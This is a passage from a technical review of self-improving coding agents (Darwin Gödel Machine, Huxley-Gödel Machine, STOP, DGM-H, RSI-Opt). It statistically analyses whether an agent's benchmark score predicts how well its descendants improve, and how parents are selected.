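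The low correlations are therefore weak evidence for either side. They don't support the assumption that a high score reliably identifies a good parent, but we can't infer from them how high and low scorers would have compared given the same number of attempts at the same stage of the search.

### What DGM's high scorers passed on

Looking only at parents and their children avoids the problem of clade size. Rong He used the DGM logs that Zhang and colleagues published to distinguish between what a child inherits and what its parent adds.

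In DGM's SWE-bench run, the line that predicts a child's score from its parent's score had a slope of 0.65. So if one parent outscored another by 10 points, its children outscored the other's by 6.5 points on average.

Better agents did not make larger improvements from parent to child, however, and they may have made smaller ones. He measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the change in score on the other half, so that a lucky score would not make a parent look like a bad improver. The slope of the change against the parent's quality was −0.15 (95% interval −0.35 to +0.02).

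Suppose a breeder is choosing between a parent that scores 50% and one that scores 20%. Based on these slopes, the first parent's children would score 19.5 points higher on average, but its edits would add 4.5 points fewer than the second's, with an interval from 10.5 points fewer to 0.6 points more. Choosing the 50% parent is a good decision if the breeder wants a high-scoring child, almost entirely because the child starts from better code.

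This doesn't show that high scorers are bad at editing. In DGM, a parent edits a copy of itself, so a high scorer starts with fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. Suppose every agent repairs 7% of the tasks it failed and breaks 8% of those it solved. An agent at 20% then gains 5.6 points and loses 1.6, a net gain of 4.0. An agent at 50% gains 3.5 and loses 4.0, a net loss of 0.5. The slope between them is −0.15, as in He's analysis, although both agents edit equally well. Better agents might even edit somewhat better and still show no advantage, because the code they edit is harder to improve.

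However, this is little comfort to a breeder who wants scores to keep rising. The hope behind a seed AI is that greater ability will outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvement. That did not happen in this run, where the average change from parent to child fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations of the search. The data are limited, since the run made just 80 attempts with one fixed pair of language models, and only 39 working children had scores that could be compared with their parents'.

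### Progress without better improvers

Scores in that run still rose from 20% to 50%, even though a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change was +1.1 points in the full DGM run, −0.7 when the starting agent wrote all the children, and +0.1 in the run without an archive. That last run did not select on scores and peaked at 23.3%. Under He's assumptions about luck and the spread of edits, that peak rules out an average gain of much more than half a point per working edit.

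The edits don't seem to have fixed the particular weaknesses that prompted them, either. For most edits, DGM picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and shows it to o1 for diagnosis. If the diagnosis helps with that task in particular, the child should solve it more often than the parent's other failures. Over 145 modifications in six runs, the children solved the chosen task 12 times, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of task made no difference. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two repositories all led to the same proposal, which was to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Such a proposal may be good, and o1's instructions do ask for general improvements, but this comparison can't detect an edit that helps with all failures equally.

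Selection can raise scores even when edits don't improve them on average. Suppose the effects of edits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is He's estimate of the real spread in the main run. The best of five children would then score an average of 7.4 points higher than its parent. If the breeder could identify that child every time, about four steps would raise the score from 20% to 50%.

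To test this idea, He simulated each run 2,000 times. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, and their effects shrank as scores approached 100%. The simulation used DGM's own rules for picking parents. The share of children that work, the spread of effects and the luck in the tests all came from the logs.

| Run on SWE-bench | Highest score in the real run | Median highest score in the simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
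|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Starting agent writes all children | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

In the simulation, an agent's score had no effect on how well it improved its children, yet scores rose about as much as the real ones. In terms of the Price equation, selection for programs that are already good, Cov(v, z), is enough to explain DGM's progress without assuming any contribution from selection for programs that improve their children more, Cov(v, z′ − z).

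That is weaker than saying it contributed nothing. He took the simulation's settings from the same runs it was supposed to match, and describes the exercise as a check that such a process would be sufficient. The simulated range for the full run is so wide that it would probably also have included the real result if good agents had been made somewhat better at editing. But anyone who cites DGM's rising scores as evidence of compounding self-improvement now has to explain why chance edits and a good filter would not have produced the same rise.

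### More children that work

The bred agents' one clear advantage over the starting agent was that more of their children worked. Zhang and colleagues had already found this on SWE-bench, and He looked at how the advantage developed over time.

| Run | Working children, SWE-bench | First half → second half | Working children, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | 49% | 43% → 55% | 75% |
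| Starting agent edits all | 33% | 42% → 23% | 23% |

At first, the two methods did about equally well on SWE-bench, as we should expect, because the agents had hardly changed yet. Later, the starting agent increasingly broke the code it was editing, while agents that edited themselves became more reliable.

The logs also include 322 attempts from both benchmarks that can be compared by the edited agent's score. When the starting agent did the editing, the odds of getting a working child fell by about 60% for every 10 points higher the edited agent scored, but when agents edited themselves, the odds rose by about a third. Ten more points would lower a 43% chance of success to about 23% in the first case and raise it to about 50% in the second. The difference between the two trends is more than four times its standard error. But the rise for self-editing agents is small compared with that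 uncertainty, so it is not clear that those with high scores are more reliable than those with low scores.

Writing a child that works at all is part of improving ability, as distinct from inherited level, and the bred agents were better at it than their ancestor. This helps in a search that keeps only the best children, because more working children mean more chances of a good one. It could also explain why final scores in DGM's ablation were lower when the starting agent wrote all the children, even if the bred agents' ideas were no better.

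But the benefit is limited, because the share of working children starts at 43% and can rise by a factor of at most 2.3. After that, further progress has to come from better edits. He compares the effect to the evolution of mutational robustness in biology, in which populations drift towards genes that tolerate mutations, but the mutations don't become more useful. Another possibility is that an agent's tools fit its own code better than the starting agent's tools do, in which case a bred agent might be no better than its ancestor at editing someone else's code.

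### Low-scoring parents with strong descendants

A search for training algorithms shows what became of individual parents over a longer period. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a system of language-model agents invent algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The system started from GRPO, an existing algorithm of this kind, and tested 63 new ones. It scored each one by using it to train the same small language model and taking a weighted average of the trained model's results on six mathematics benchmarks.

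The search picked three parents in each of 21 rounds. In 10 rounds, the parent with the highest score also led to the best later descendant. If scores had no predictive value, this would happen in 7 rounds on average, and in 10 or more about 12% of the time. So the score did slightly better than guessing, but not by enough to rule out luck. The rounds also aren't independent, since one good algorithm can descend from parents in several of them.

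In one round that Xia and colleagues describe, the order reversed completely:

| Parent | Its score | Best descendant's score |
|---|---|---|
| ZA-GRPO | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Anchor-GRPO | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| BN-GRPO | 44.2 | 52.5 |

Keeping only the top scorer, ZA-GRPO, would have eliminated BN-GRPO, whose line produced the best algorithm of the search. But ZA-GRPO led by only about 3 points, and 2 of those came from solving three more problems on AIME24, a set of thirty competition problems. A second training run might well have reversed their order.

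Reversals were possible partly because improvement was common. Later results are available for 62 of the search's 63 choices of a parent. In 43 of these, the parent had a descendant that scored higher, by a median of 2.6 points. Of 33 parents that scored below the original GRPO, 27 had a descendant that scored above it. However, these figures compare one parent's score with the best of all its later descendants. Even if changes had no effect on average, luck alone would often make the best of several descendants score higher than the parent, especially when the parent's own score was unlucky.

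The way the search picked parents also made reversals more likely. It considered performance, diversity, and a forecast of how good a parent's descendants would be, so an algorithm with a low score could be chosen only if it did well on at least one of the other criteria. To the extent that those criteria identify good parents, the low scorers among the chosen parents will have better prospects than low scorers in general.

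The same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the children of all these parents, whereas DGM's agents wrote their own. The data therefore show whether a high-scoring algorithm is a good starting point for a separate model to improve, but not whether a better program is also better at writing programs.

### Four parents and one editor

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by giving every parent the same number of children, whatever its score. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents produced by four recent methods for evolving harnesses. It put the final agent from each method into each of four pools, one for every combination of two benchmarks and two types of harness. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, which has banking tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has terminal tasks. The harnesses were MiniSWE, which allowed changes to its source code, and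 Codex, which allowed changes only to outer parts such as prompts and configuration.

The same procedure wrote three children for each of these 16 parents. It ran the parent on 50 training tasks, analysed what went wrong and proposed a change. The experimenters then tested parents and children eight times on each of 27 banking tasks or 20 terminal tasks that the procedure had not used. A parent's mean improvement was the average score of its three children minus its own score. The average included children that a normal search would have rejected.

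In none of the four pools did the parent with the highest test score have the largest mean improvement. This is only weak evidence against selecting by score, because there are so few pools. If score had no connection with improvement, the top scorer in a pool of four would have a 3/4 chance of not being the best parent, and the chance of this happening in all four pools would be (3/4)⁴, or 32%.

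The true probability is higher still, because the same test score is used both to rank a parent and to calculate its improvement, so luck makes top scorers seem worse at improving than they are. Retesting the parents would have removed this bias.

They also checked how often three existing selection rules would have picked the best parent in each pool. These rules used scores from training or validation tasks, so luck on the final test could not distort their choices in the same way. Random selection would pick the best parent 25% of the time.

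| Pool | Best parent's mean improvement | How often the rules picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | −2.0 points | 17.5% |
| Banking, Codex | +19.6 points | 8.8% |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | +4.0 points | 59.5% |
| Terminal, Codex | +1.5 points | 55.7% |

The rules did much better than chance on terminal tasks but worse on banking tasks. Across all four pools, they found the best parent 35% of the time, slightly better than guessing. So although the top test scorer failed four times in this experiment, the results also provide some evidence that scores help, at least on coding tasks.

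It is often unclear which parent was best. Even with eight tests per task, luck can give the mean improvement on the 20 terminal tasks a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points. The winning improvements of 4.0 and 1.5 points are smaller than that, so they could be luck. In the first banking pool, the best parent was the one whose children got worse the least. Only the improvement of 19.6 points is clearly too large to be luck, and the rules found that improvement's parent least often.

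Using a common procedure makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiment measures how much a given editor can improve each parent. A parent that scores well because of a simple, clean harness may be easy to improve, while one that scores equally well through dozens of special rules may not be. This measurement is useful when an outside system makes all the changes, as in the search for training algorithms. In a seed AI, the parent is also the editor, so its skill at improving agents matters too, and it might be very good at that even if its own code is hard for others to improve.

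Testing whether a high score goes with that ability would require different agents to edit the same program. In DGM's main run, the editor and the program it edits both change from one parent to the next. The editor stays fixed in DGM's ablation with the starting agent, in the four pools, and in the search for training algorithms. None of these compares a high-scoring agent with a low-scoring one editing the same code.

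## Tests that ask a program to improve another program

One way to compare how well programs improve other programs is to give them all the same program to edit and score the results. No candidate then benefits from inheriting a better starting point, so any difference in scores comes from the candidates' edits or from luck. The 2007 IQ-function similarly scored a program by the programs it generated.

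### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this idea to programs they call *improvers*. An improver takes a task and an existing solution, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns one of them. The solutions are code, and every task comes with a utility function u that scores them. The improver's own score, its *meta-utility*, is the average quality of the solutions it returns:

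û(I) = (1/n) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over n tasks

- I is the improver, and L is the language model, which never changes.
- s is the solution that the improver starts from.
- I(u, s, L) is the solution that it returns, and u gives that solution's score.

Suppose the starting solutions to two tasks score 40 and 50. Improver A raises the scores to 60 and 70, and improver B raises them to 45 and 65. A's meta-utility is 65 and B's is 55. The formula uses final quality instead of the gain, but because both improvers start from the same solutions, A's 10-point lead also equals the difference between their average gains of 20 and 10.

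An improver is itself a program with a score, so improving it is just another task:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

STOP gives each improver its own code as the solution to improve, with the meta-utility as the utility function. The seed improver, which the researchers wrote, prompts the model for several new versions, scores each by running it on all the tasks, and returns the one with the highest score. STOP keeps only that version, rather than an archive, and uses it as the improver in the next round.

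The main test task was learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Average accuracy on new problems rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more.

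The initial scores ranked these two models in the wrong order for self-improvement, even though they came from a direct test of improvement. Before any self-improvement, the seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4's more complex solutions, which more often ran out of time.

Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one of GPT-3.5's mistakes shows how this can happen. It sometimes proposed a strategy that did little harm to the task's solution but damaged the improver, such as randomly replacing text in a small share of lines. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact 90% of the time and a 50-line improver only 61%, so a test on short programs may miss the weakness.

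Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had evolved on the parity task and ran it on five other tasks without further changes:

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (logic formulas) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (dividing a network) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
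| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The evolved improver did better on all five tasks, although the gain on quadratic assignment was small. While rewriting the improvers, GPT-4 received only placeholders where the task would go, so it couldn't tailor the improvers to parity problems. It mostly added general search methods, such as keeping several of the best solutions and developing each further. Since the researchers chose a good improver for this comparison, an average one would probably have gained less.

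The test also depends on a correct utility function. In an early version of the parity task, code that returned predictions in an array of the wrong shape scored over 1,000% accuracy.

### Moving an evolved improver to a new domain

STOP's improvers do nothing but improve other programs. Most agents have some other task, and skill at that task may have little to do with skill at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Writing better poems would not necessarily make it better at modifying its own code.

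Their system, DGM-H, is the successor to DGM, and Xie and colleagues later added forecasts to it. DGM-H has a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which writes the modifications. Both are parts of one editable program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. In DGM, agents could not alter the step in which o1 proposed the changes. DGM-H's first meta agent receives the code, earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

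Editable improvement procedures date back at least to the 1980s, when Lenat's Eurisko could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Eurisko's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. DGM-H uses automatic tests instead.

To measure how good a meta agent is at improving task agents, Zhang and colleagues define *improvement@k*:

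imp@k = test score of the best of k new task agents − test score of the initial task agent

The meta agent writes all k task agents, each by modifying the initial agent or one of its descendants. It stays frozen, so the measure excludes any improvement it might make to itself. The experimenters pick the task agent that does best on validation tasks and score it on separate test tasks, so a lucky validation score doesn't inflate the result.

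The researchers first ran DGM-H on two tasks together, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and designing reward functions to train a simulated robot. From each of five runs, they took one program whose descendants had improved strongly on it. They then moved these programs to a new domain, the grading of solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and measured imp@50. They also moved the task agent and the meta agent separately to isolate the effect of each.

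| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The first and third rows compare different editors working on the same code, which DGM's logs don't do. All five runs with the evolved meta agents gained at least 0.55, while no run with the initial meta agent gained more than 0.13. Agents from a version of DGM that people had customised for the first two tasks didn't transfer, with a median of 0.00.

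The evolved meta agents had acquired methods that help improve almost anything, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on what had worked. In one note, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent scored 0 on mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't grade. Fixing the format alone may raise the score a lot. The same problem affects the results on conference papers, where DGM-H's median score rose from 0 to 0.71. An agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so much of that rise requires no skill at judging papers. The initial meta agent failed to fix the format in 50 attempts, which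 is still a weakness, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the evolved meta agents are at making improvements once the format is fixed.

Two further results suggest that later improvements were much smaller. In one experiment, the evolved programs could continue to modify themselves for 200 rounds on mathematics grading. They reached a median score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for DGM-H runs that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant. The runs that started from scratch had nearly caught up, whereas the evolved programs' lead should have grown if their advantage had compounded. Both groups may have been approaching the limit of what the fixed language model could do.

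In the other experiment, an evolved meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a good human-designed grader. On the full benchmark, the best resulting agent raised accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%. This 4-point gain is probably more relevant to a seed AI than the 63-point gain, because a self-improving program soon has to improve programs that already work.

DGM-H found these meta agents by choosing parents according to their task scores and number of children, and it measured imp@50 only afterwards. The transfer experiment shows that the search produced better improvers, but not that task scores would have identified those improvers.

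### Policies for training neural networks

An *optimizer* is the program that calculates how to adjust a neural network's weights at each step of training. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) lets a language-model agent rewrite the optimizer up to 20 times while a network trains. The agent works from a *policy*, which consists of a prompt, a playbook of written advice, a library of code and a schedule for its decisions. A separate meta-agent rewrites the policy based on earlier runs, and an archive keeps all valid versions. A policy's score therefore depends on how well it helps an agent improve another program.

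The score is the number of standard deviations by which the trained networks beat the results of a standard recipe, averaged over three training tasks. This unit can make a small improvement look large. For a small language model, the best evolved policy lowered the loss, a measure of error, by only about 4%, from 4.480 to 4.307. This counts as 21.6 standard deviations because the standard recipe's results hardly vary between runs. On an image task, accuracy rose from 94.60% to 94.78%, which counts as 1.1 standard deviations.

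Over five generations, the meta-agents wrote 20 new policies. Claude Opus 5.5 served as both the meta-agent and the agent that rewrote the optimizers. Lu and colleagues then tested the best policy on the three tasks used in the search and on six unseen ones: three ordinary machine-learning tasks and three physics equations. They also gave it to two other language models.

| Model | Seen tasks, no policy | Seen tasks, evolved policy | Unseen tasks, no policy | Unseen tasks, evolved policy |
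|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 10.48 | 14.33 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.33 | 14.10 | −0.36 | 3.11 |
| GPT-6.1 | 9.90 | 14.21 | 0.80 | 4.30 |

The policy improved all three models' results on the seen tasks. On the unseen tasks, it helped both GPT models but not Opus, which had written it. The abstract doesn't show this difference because it gives the gain on seen tasks for Opus and the gain on unseen tasks for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that the policy helps where a model's own choices are weak and can interfere where they are already good.

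The decline for Opus may be due to chance. Its average results improved on four of the six unseen tasks, with accuracy rising 3 percentage points on images with some wrong labels. On another image task, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.5%, and this counted for more because the standard recipe's results vary less there. With only three runs per condition, the standard error of that 1.1-point difference is about 1.0 point. GPT-6.1's gain of 6.4 points on the same task is almost eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

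The search also appears to have specialised in the three seen tasks. On the three unseen machine-learning tasks, Opus scored 8.71 without a policy, 9.75 with the best policy after the first generation, 7.51 after the third and 8.23 at the end, though its score on the seen tasks rose throughout. The first generation mostly added general advice, such as lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, while later ones added more recipes for the seen tasks. So an improver can overfit to the programs the breeder tests it on, as an ordinary agent can overfit to a benchmark.

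Unlike the other two systems, RSI-Opt never changes its meta-agent's instructions. The meta-agent therefore doesn't get better at improving policies, even though the policies get better at improving optimizers. Lu and colleagues did not run a control search with the same budget in which every new policy started from the original one. Without that control, we can't tell whether building on earlier policies helped more than making 20 independent attempts.

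### A speed-up in one part of AI development

AI companies test their models on improvement tasks from their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. In one test, Anthropic gives a model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The BeInCrypto news article *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 3x in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached 52x by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

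Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained 2x acceleration of development attributable to AI. The 52x figure, also from Anthropic, measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much sooner researchers finish their work.

Even a 52-fold speed-up of part of the work could have a modest effect overall, because the parts that AI doesn't speed up soon take most of the time. If a share p of development time goes to work that becomes 52 times as fast, and the rest stays the same, development as a whole becomes 1/(1 − p + p/52) times as fast. If p is 50%, development becomes 1.96 times as fast.

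Deciding what to work on may be one of those parts. Anthropic divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. The training-code task is engineering, and someone else sets its goal. BeInCrypto also reports on a test of research judgment, in which a model is given a session up to the point where a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the test includes only cases where the researcher went wrong, so it doesn't show that the model chooses better than researchers in general.

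A program's score on one improvement task can therefore rise a great deal without the whole cycle speeding up as much. The score could still rank candidates correctly, but it is a poor measure of how fast the whole process is improving.

### What an improvement task leaves out

These tests measure the ability to improve programs more directly than coding benchmarks do, but they usually cover only one step of improvement. STOP's meta-utility scores a single use of an improver. Imp@50 covers fifty modifications, but the meta agent can't apply any of them to itself. A breeder could let each candidate modify itself for a few rounds before the test. The test would then partly measure the candidate's ability to improve itself, but it would require more compute.

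The test's designer supplies the goal. STOP shows the language model the source code of the utility function, and Zelikman and colleagues found that substantial improvements became rarer when they replaced this code with a description in English. An improver may therefore do well when given a precise objective but much worse when it has to work out for itself what is wrong with a program.

The programs to be improved are also small. One of STOP's evolved improvers is only a few dozen lines long, and the language model in RSI-Opt's training tasks has 34 million parameters. Ren and colleagues distinguish between improving an agent's underlying model and improving the scaffold, or harness, around it, and they describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse. STOP, DGM-H and RSI-Opt leave the weights of the agents' own language models unchanged. Asking candidates to train a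 better language model would be a more realistic test of whether they can build a successor, but each test item would require a training run.

These tests take a lot of computation, even with small programs. In STOP, if an improver tries ten solutions on each of five tasks, scoring it requires generating 50 solutions, and picking the best of ten improvers requires 500. For DGM-H, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds of modification use about 33 million tokens, or 0.33 million per round, and that testing an agent on 100 grading tasks uses 0.11 million. At those rates, measuring imp@50 once uses about 22 million tokens, 200 times as many as testing one agent directly.

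The earlier formula, expected gain equals intensity times correlation times spread, shows when the improvement test is worth the extra tokens. Writing ten programs and measuring imp@50 for each takes about as many tokens as writing 500 programs and giving each an ordinary test. Picking the best of ten gives an intensity of 1.54, and picking the best of 500 gives about 3.04. The improvement test is therefore the better choice only if it correlates at least about twice as strongly with improving ability. If an ordinary score has a correlation of 0.3, the improvement test needs about 0.6. If an ordinary score already has a correlation above about 0.5, even a perfect improvement test would give a smaller expected gain for the same number of tokens.

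A shorter version with five modifications instead of fifty would need about a tenth of the computation, but luck would affect the result more. A breeder can also avoid most of the computation by scoring a program on the children it already produces during the search.

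## Choosing parents by their descendants' scores

The 2007 breeding experiment already selected programs by their children's results in a simple way, since a Challenger became a Master only after one of its children had set a record.

### Two precursors

Schmidhuber's earlier systems used the *success-story algorithm*, which undoes self-modifications that have not led to faster reward. At each checkpoint, it keeps a change only if the program has collected reward faster since that change than since the start or any earlier surviving change. Wang and colleagues cite papers on the algorithm from 1996 and 1997.

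Suppose a program has earned 200 points in 100 hours, or 2.0 per hour. It made change A at hour 40, when it had 50 points, and change B at hour 80, when it had 160. It has earned 2.5 points per hour since A but only 2.0 since B, so it undoes B and keeps A.

The reward rate since change A includes the hours after change B, so a change is judged partly by the later changes it led to. But the algorithm follows a single run of one program, so it cannot compare the result with what would have happened without the change. If rewards became easier to get after hour 40 for some unrelated reason, the algorithm keeps A even though A didn't cause the improvement.

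*Evolvability search*, a method from evolutionary computation, tests each candidate's offspring directly. It mutates each candidate many times and selects the candidates whose mutants behave in the most varied ways. However, mutants can vary widely without improving on their parent. The method also has to test every mutant, so with twenty mutants per candidate, it needs twenty times as many tests as scoring the candidates themselves.

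### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine works

Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to choose parents by the results of their clades, using only the children that the search produces anyway. DGM and SICA write a child and then test it on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. At each step, HGM instead either has one agent write a child or runs one agent on one task.

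HGM adds an agent whenever the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of task runs so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 runs and about 55 after 800. The average number of runs per agent therefore rises slowly, from about 6 to about 15.

To judge an agent as a parent, HGM pools all results in its clade, including the agent's own:

estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

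Take a clade of three agents, A, B and C, and an agent D from another branch:

| Agent | Own result | Pooled result of its clade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| B, child of A | 6 of 10 (60%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| C, child of B | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| D, no children | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

D has a better score than A, but A has the better clade.

HGM does not always pick the agent with the highest pooled result. It uses *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution of plausible pass rates, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is

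Beta(τ·(1 + passes), τ·(1 + failures))

The distribution centres close to the observed pass rate and narrows as results accumulate, so an agent with few results still occasionally gets a high draw. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. At the start, τ is 1 and D's draw beats A's about 25% of the time. When a tenth of the budget is left, τ is 10 and D's draw beats A's only about 2% of the time. HGM therefore tries many parents early and concentrates on the apparent best ones towards the end.

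A separate draw selects the agent to test next. It works the same way but uses each agent's own passes and failures, so strong agents get more tests. Wang and colleagues want this because CMP concerns the best program in a clade, while the pooled result is an average. Giving the best agents more tests pulls the average towards their results. In the example the effect is small. A's pooled result is 58%, compared with 57% if A, B and C had all taken the same number of tests, and both figures are well below C's own result of 70%.

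At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its pass rate. In the experiments, this estimate was the first percentile of the agent's plausible pass rates. The estimate is 53% for an agent that passed 9 of 10 tasks and 70% for an agent that passed 50 of 60, so HGM ranks the second agent higher although its observed pass rate is lower.

### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues justify HGM by proving that perfect knowledge of CMP is enough to imitate a Gödel machine under certain assumptions, including that only the final agent counts and that trials can be repeated.

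The machine in the theorem has a much narrower choice than HGM. Given one parent, one child and the remaining budget, it keeps one of the two agents and can never return to the other. The right choice in that case is the agent with the higher CMP.

The theorem doesn't show how close HGM's pooled result comes to the true CMP, and it would hold even if HGM estimated CMP at random.

It isn't even clear that HGM would do better with the true CMP. HGM keeps all its agents, and if B descends from A, the best program in B's clade is also in A's. A's true CMP will therefore almost always be at least as high as B's, and the starting agent's will usually be the highest. A search that always expanded the agent with the highest true CMP would keep going back to the starting agent. The pooled result is an average, so B can rank above A, which avoids this problem.

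The right quantity for choosing among all agents in a tree is what Wang and colleagues call *global metaproductivity*. An agent's global metaproductivity is the expected quality of the program that the search finally returns, from anywhere in the tree, if that agent writes the next child. Wang and colleagues consider this too hard to estimate, so they use CMP instead.

The assumption that every self-modification uses one unit of budget also failed in practice, because one agent that HGM produced had learned to make several self-modifications in a single step.

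### How well the pooled result predicts

Without weighting, the correlations between HGM's estimate and empirical CMP were 0.512 on SWE-bench and 0.873 on Polyglot, compared with the weighted 0.778 and 0.626 given earlier. All four are higher than 0.444, the highest correlation for DGM's or SICA's scores.

A direct comparison would have been circular, because an agent's empirical CMP is the best score among its descendants, and the pooled result includes that score. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the agent's own results and the entire branch, starting from one of its children, that contains its best descendant. In the example, this leaves no results for A, since its best descendant, C, is in B's branch. A would have a prediction only if it had another child. If that child passed 9 of 20 tasks, the prediction would be 45%, and the value to predict would be 70%.

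The correlations can therefore cover only agents with at least two children. A tree of 55 agents can have at most 27 of these, and the real number was probably much lower. In such a small sample, a few large clades can dominate the weighted figure, which may be why weighting raises the correlation on SWE-bench and lowers it on Polyglot. HGM's figures also come from its own search tree, so they aren't directly comparable with DGM's.

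The correlations do not show that the pooled result identifies agents that make better edits, even if its predictions are accurate. A's two children start from the same code and so inherit the same level of performance, which alone will tend to make one branch's scores resemble the other's.

### Results

All three systems had a budget of 800 task runs and started from the same agent.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
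|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | broke down | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM solved 34 tasks on SWE-bench and DGM solved 32. HGM's lead on Polyglot is apparently two tasks as well, since the percentages there all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. Running the same agent twice on 60 tasks can easily change its score by that much. The difference in computing time is far larger. DGM used 2.4 times as much as HGM on SWE-bench and almost 7 times as much on Polyglot.

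A longer run gives better evidence that HGM improves agents. It used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 task runs, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because HGM had selected the agent on those same tasks, Wang and colleagues also tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. On the 207 tasks that were not in SWE-bench Verified, the selected agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

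The paper's claim of human-level agent design rests on a comparison with SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system with officially checked results. With the same language model, GPT-5 mini, SWE-agent solved 39.6% of the 207 tasks, one task fewer than HGM's agent. That is a tie, but a good result for an automatic search. With GPT-5, HGM's agent also solved one more task than the best checked entry, but that entry used Claude 4 Sonnet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

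In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran HGM with a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and got mixed results on transfer. The agent evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse than its ancestor on the harder SWE-bench Pro (13.3% against 16.7%) and slightly better on SWE-bench Multilingual (43.3% against 41.7%). The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to two DeepSeek models, raising their scores on the same tasks from 50% to 60% and from 45% to 70%.

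### The estimator or the scheduling

HGM differs from DGM in how it picks parents, allocates tests, decides when to add agents and chooses the final agent. It also runs steps in parallel, starting a new one on each processor as soon as the last finishes. Comparing the complete systems can't show how much each difference contributes.

The estimator probably accounts for little of the saving in CPU-hours. Every system had the same budget of task runs, so HGM did not save time by needing fewer tests. Wang and colleagues expected the saving to come from running in parallel. SIFT also writes and tests agents in parallel, and Fu and colleagues found that this accounted for most of its speed-up, averaged over five runs. Using the judge to choose parents before their tests had finished contributed a smaller part.

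The small gain in accuracy could come from the estimator, but it could also have other causes, such as the number of agents HGM creates. At 60 tasks per agent, 800 runs are enough for only 13 agents, while HGM's rule creates about 55. HGM can create that many because it stops testing agents that do badly. Creating more agents raises the expected score of the best one, even if the search picks parents at random.

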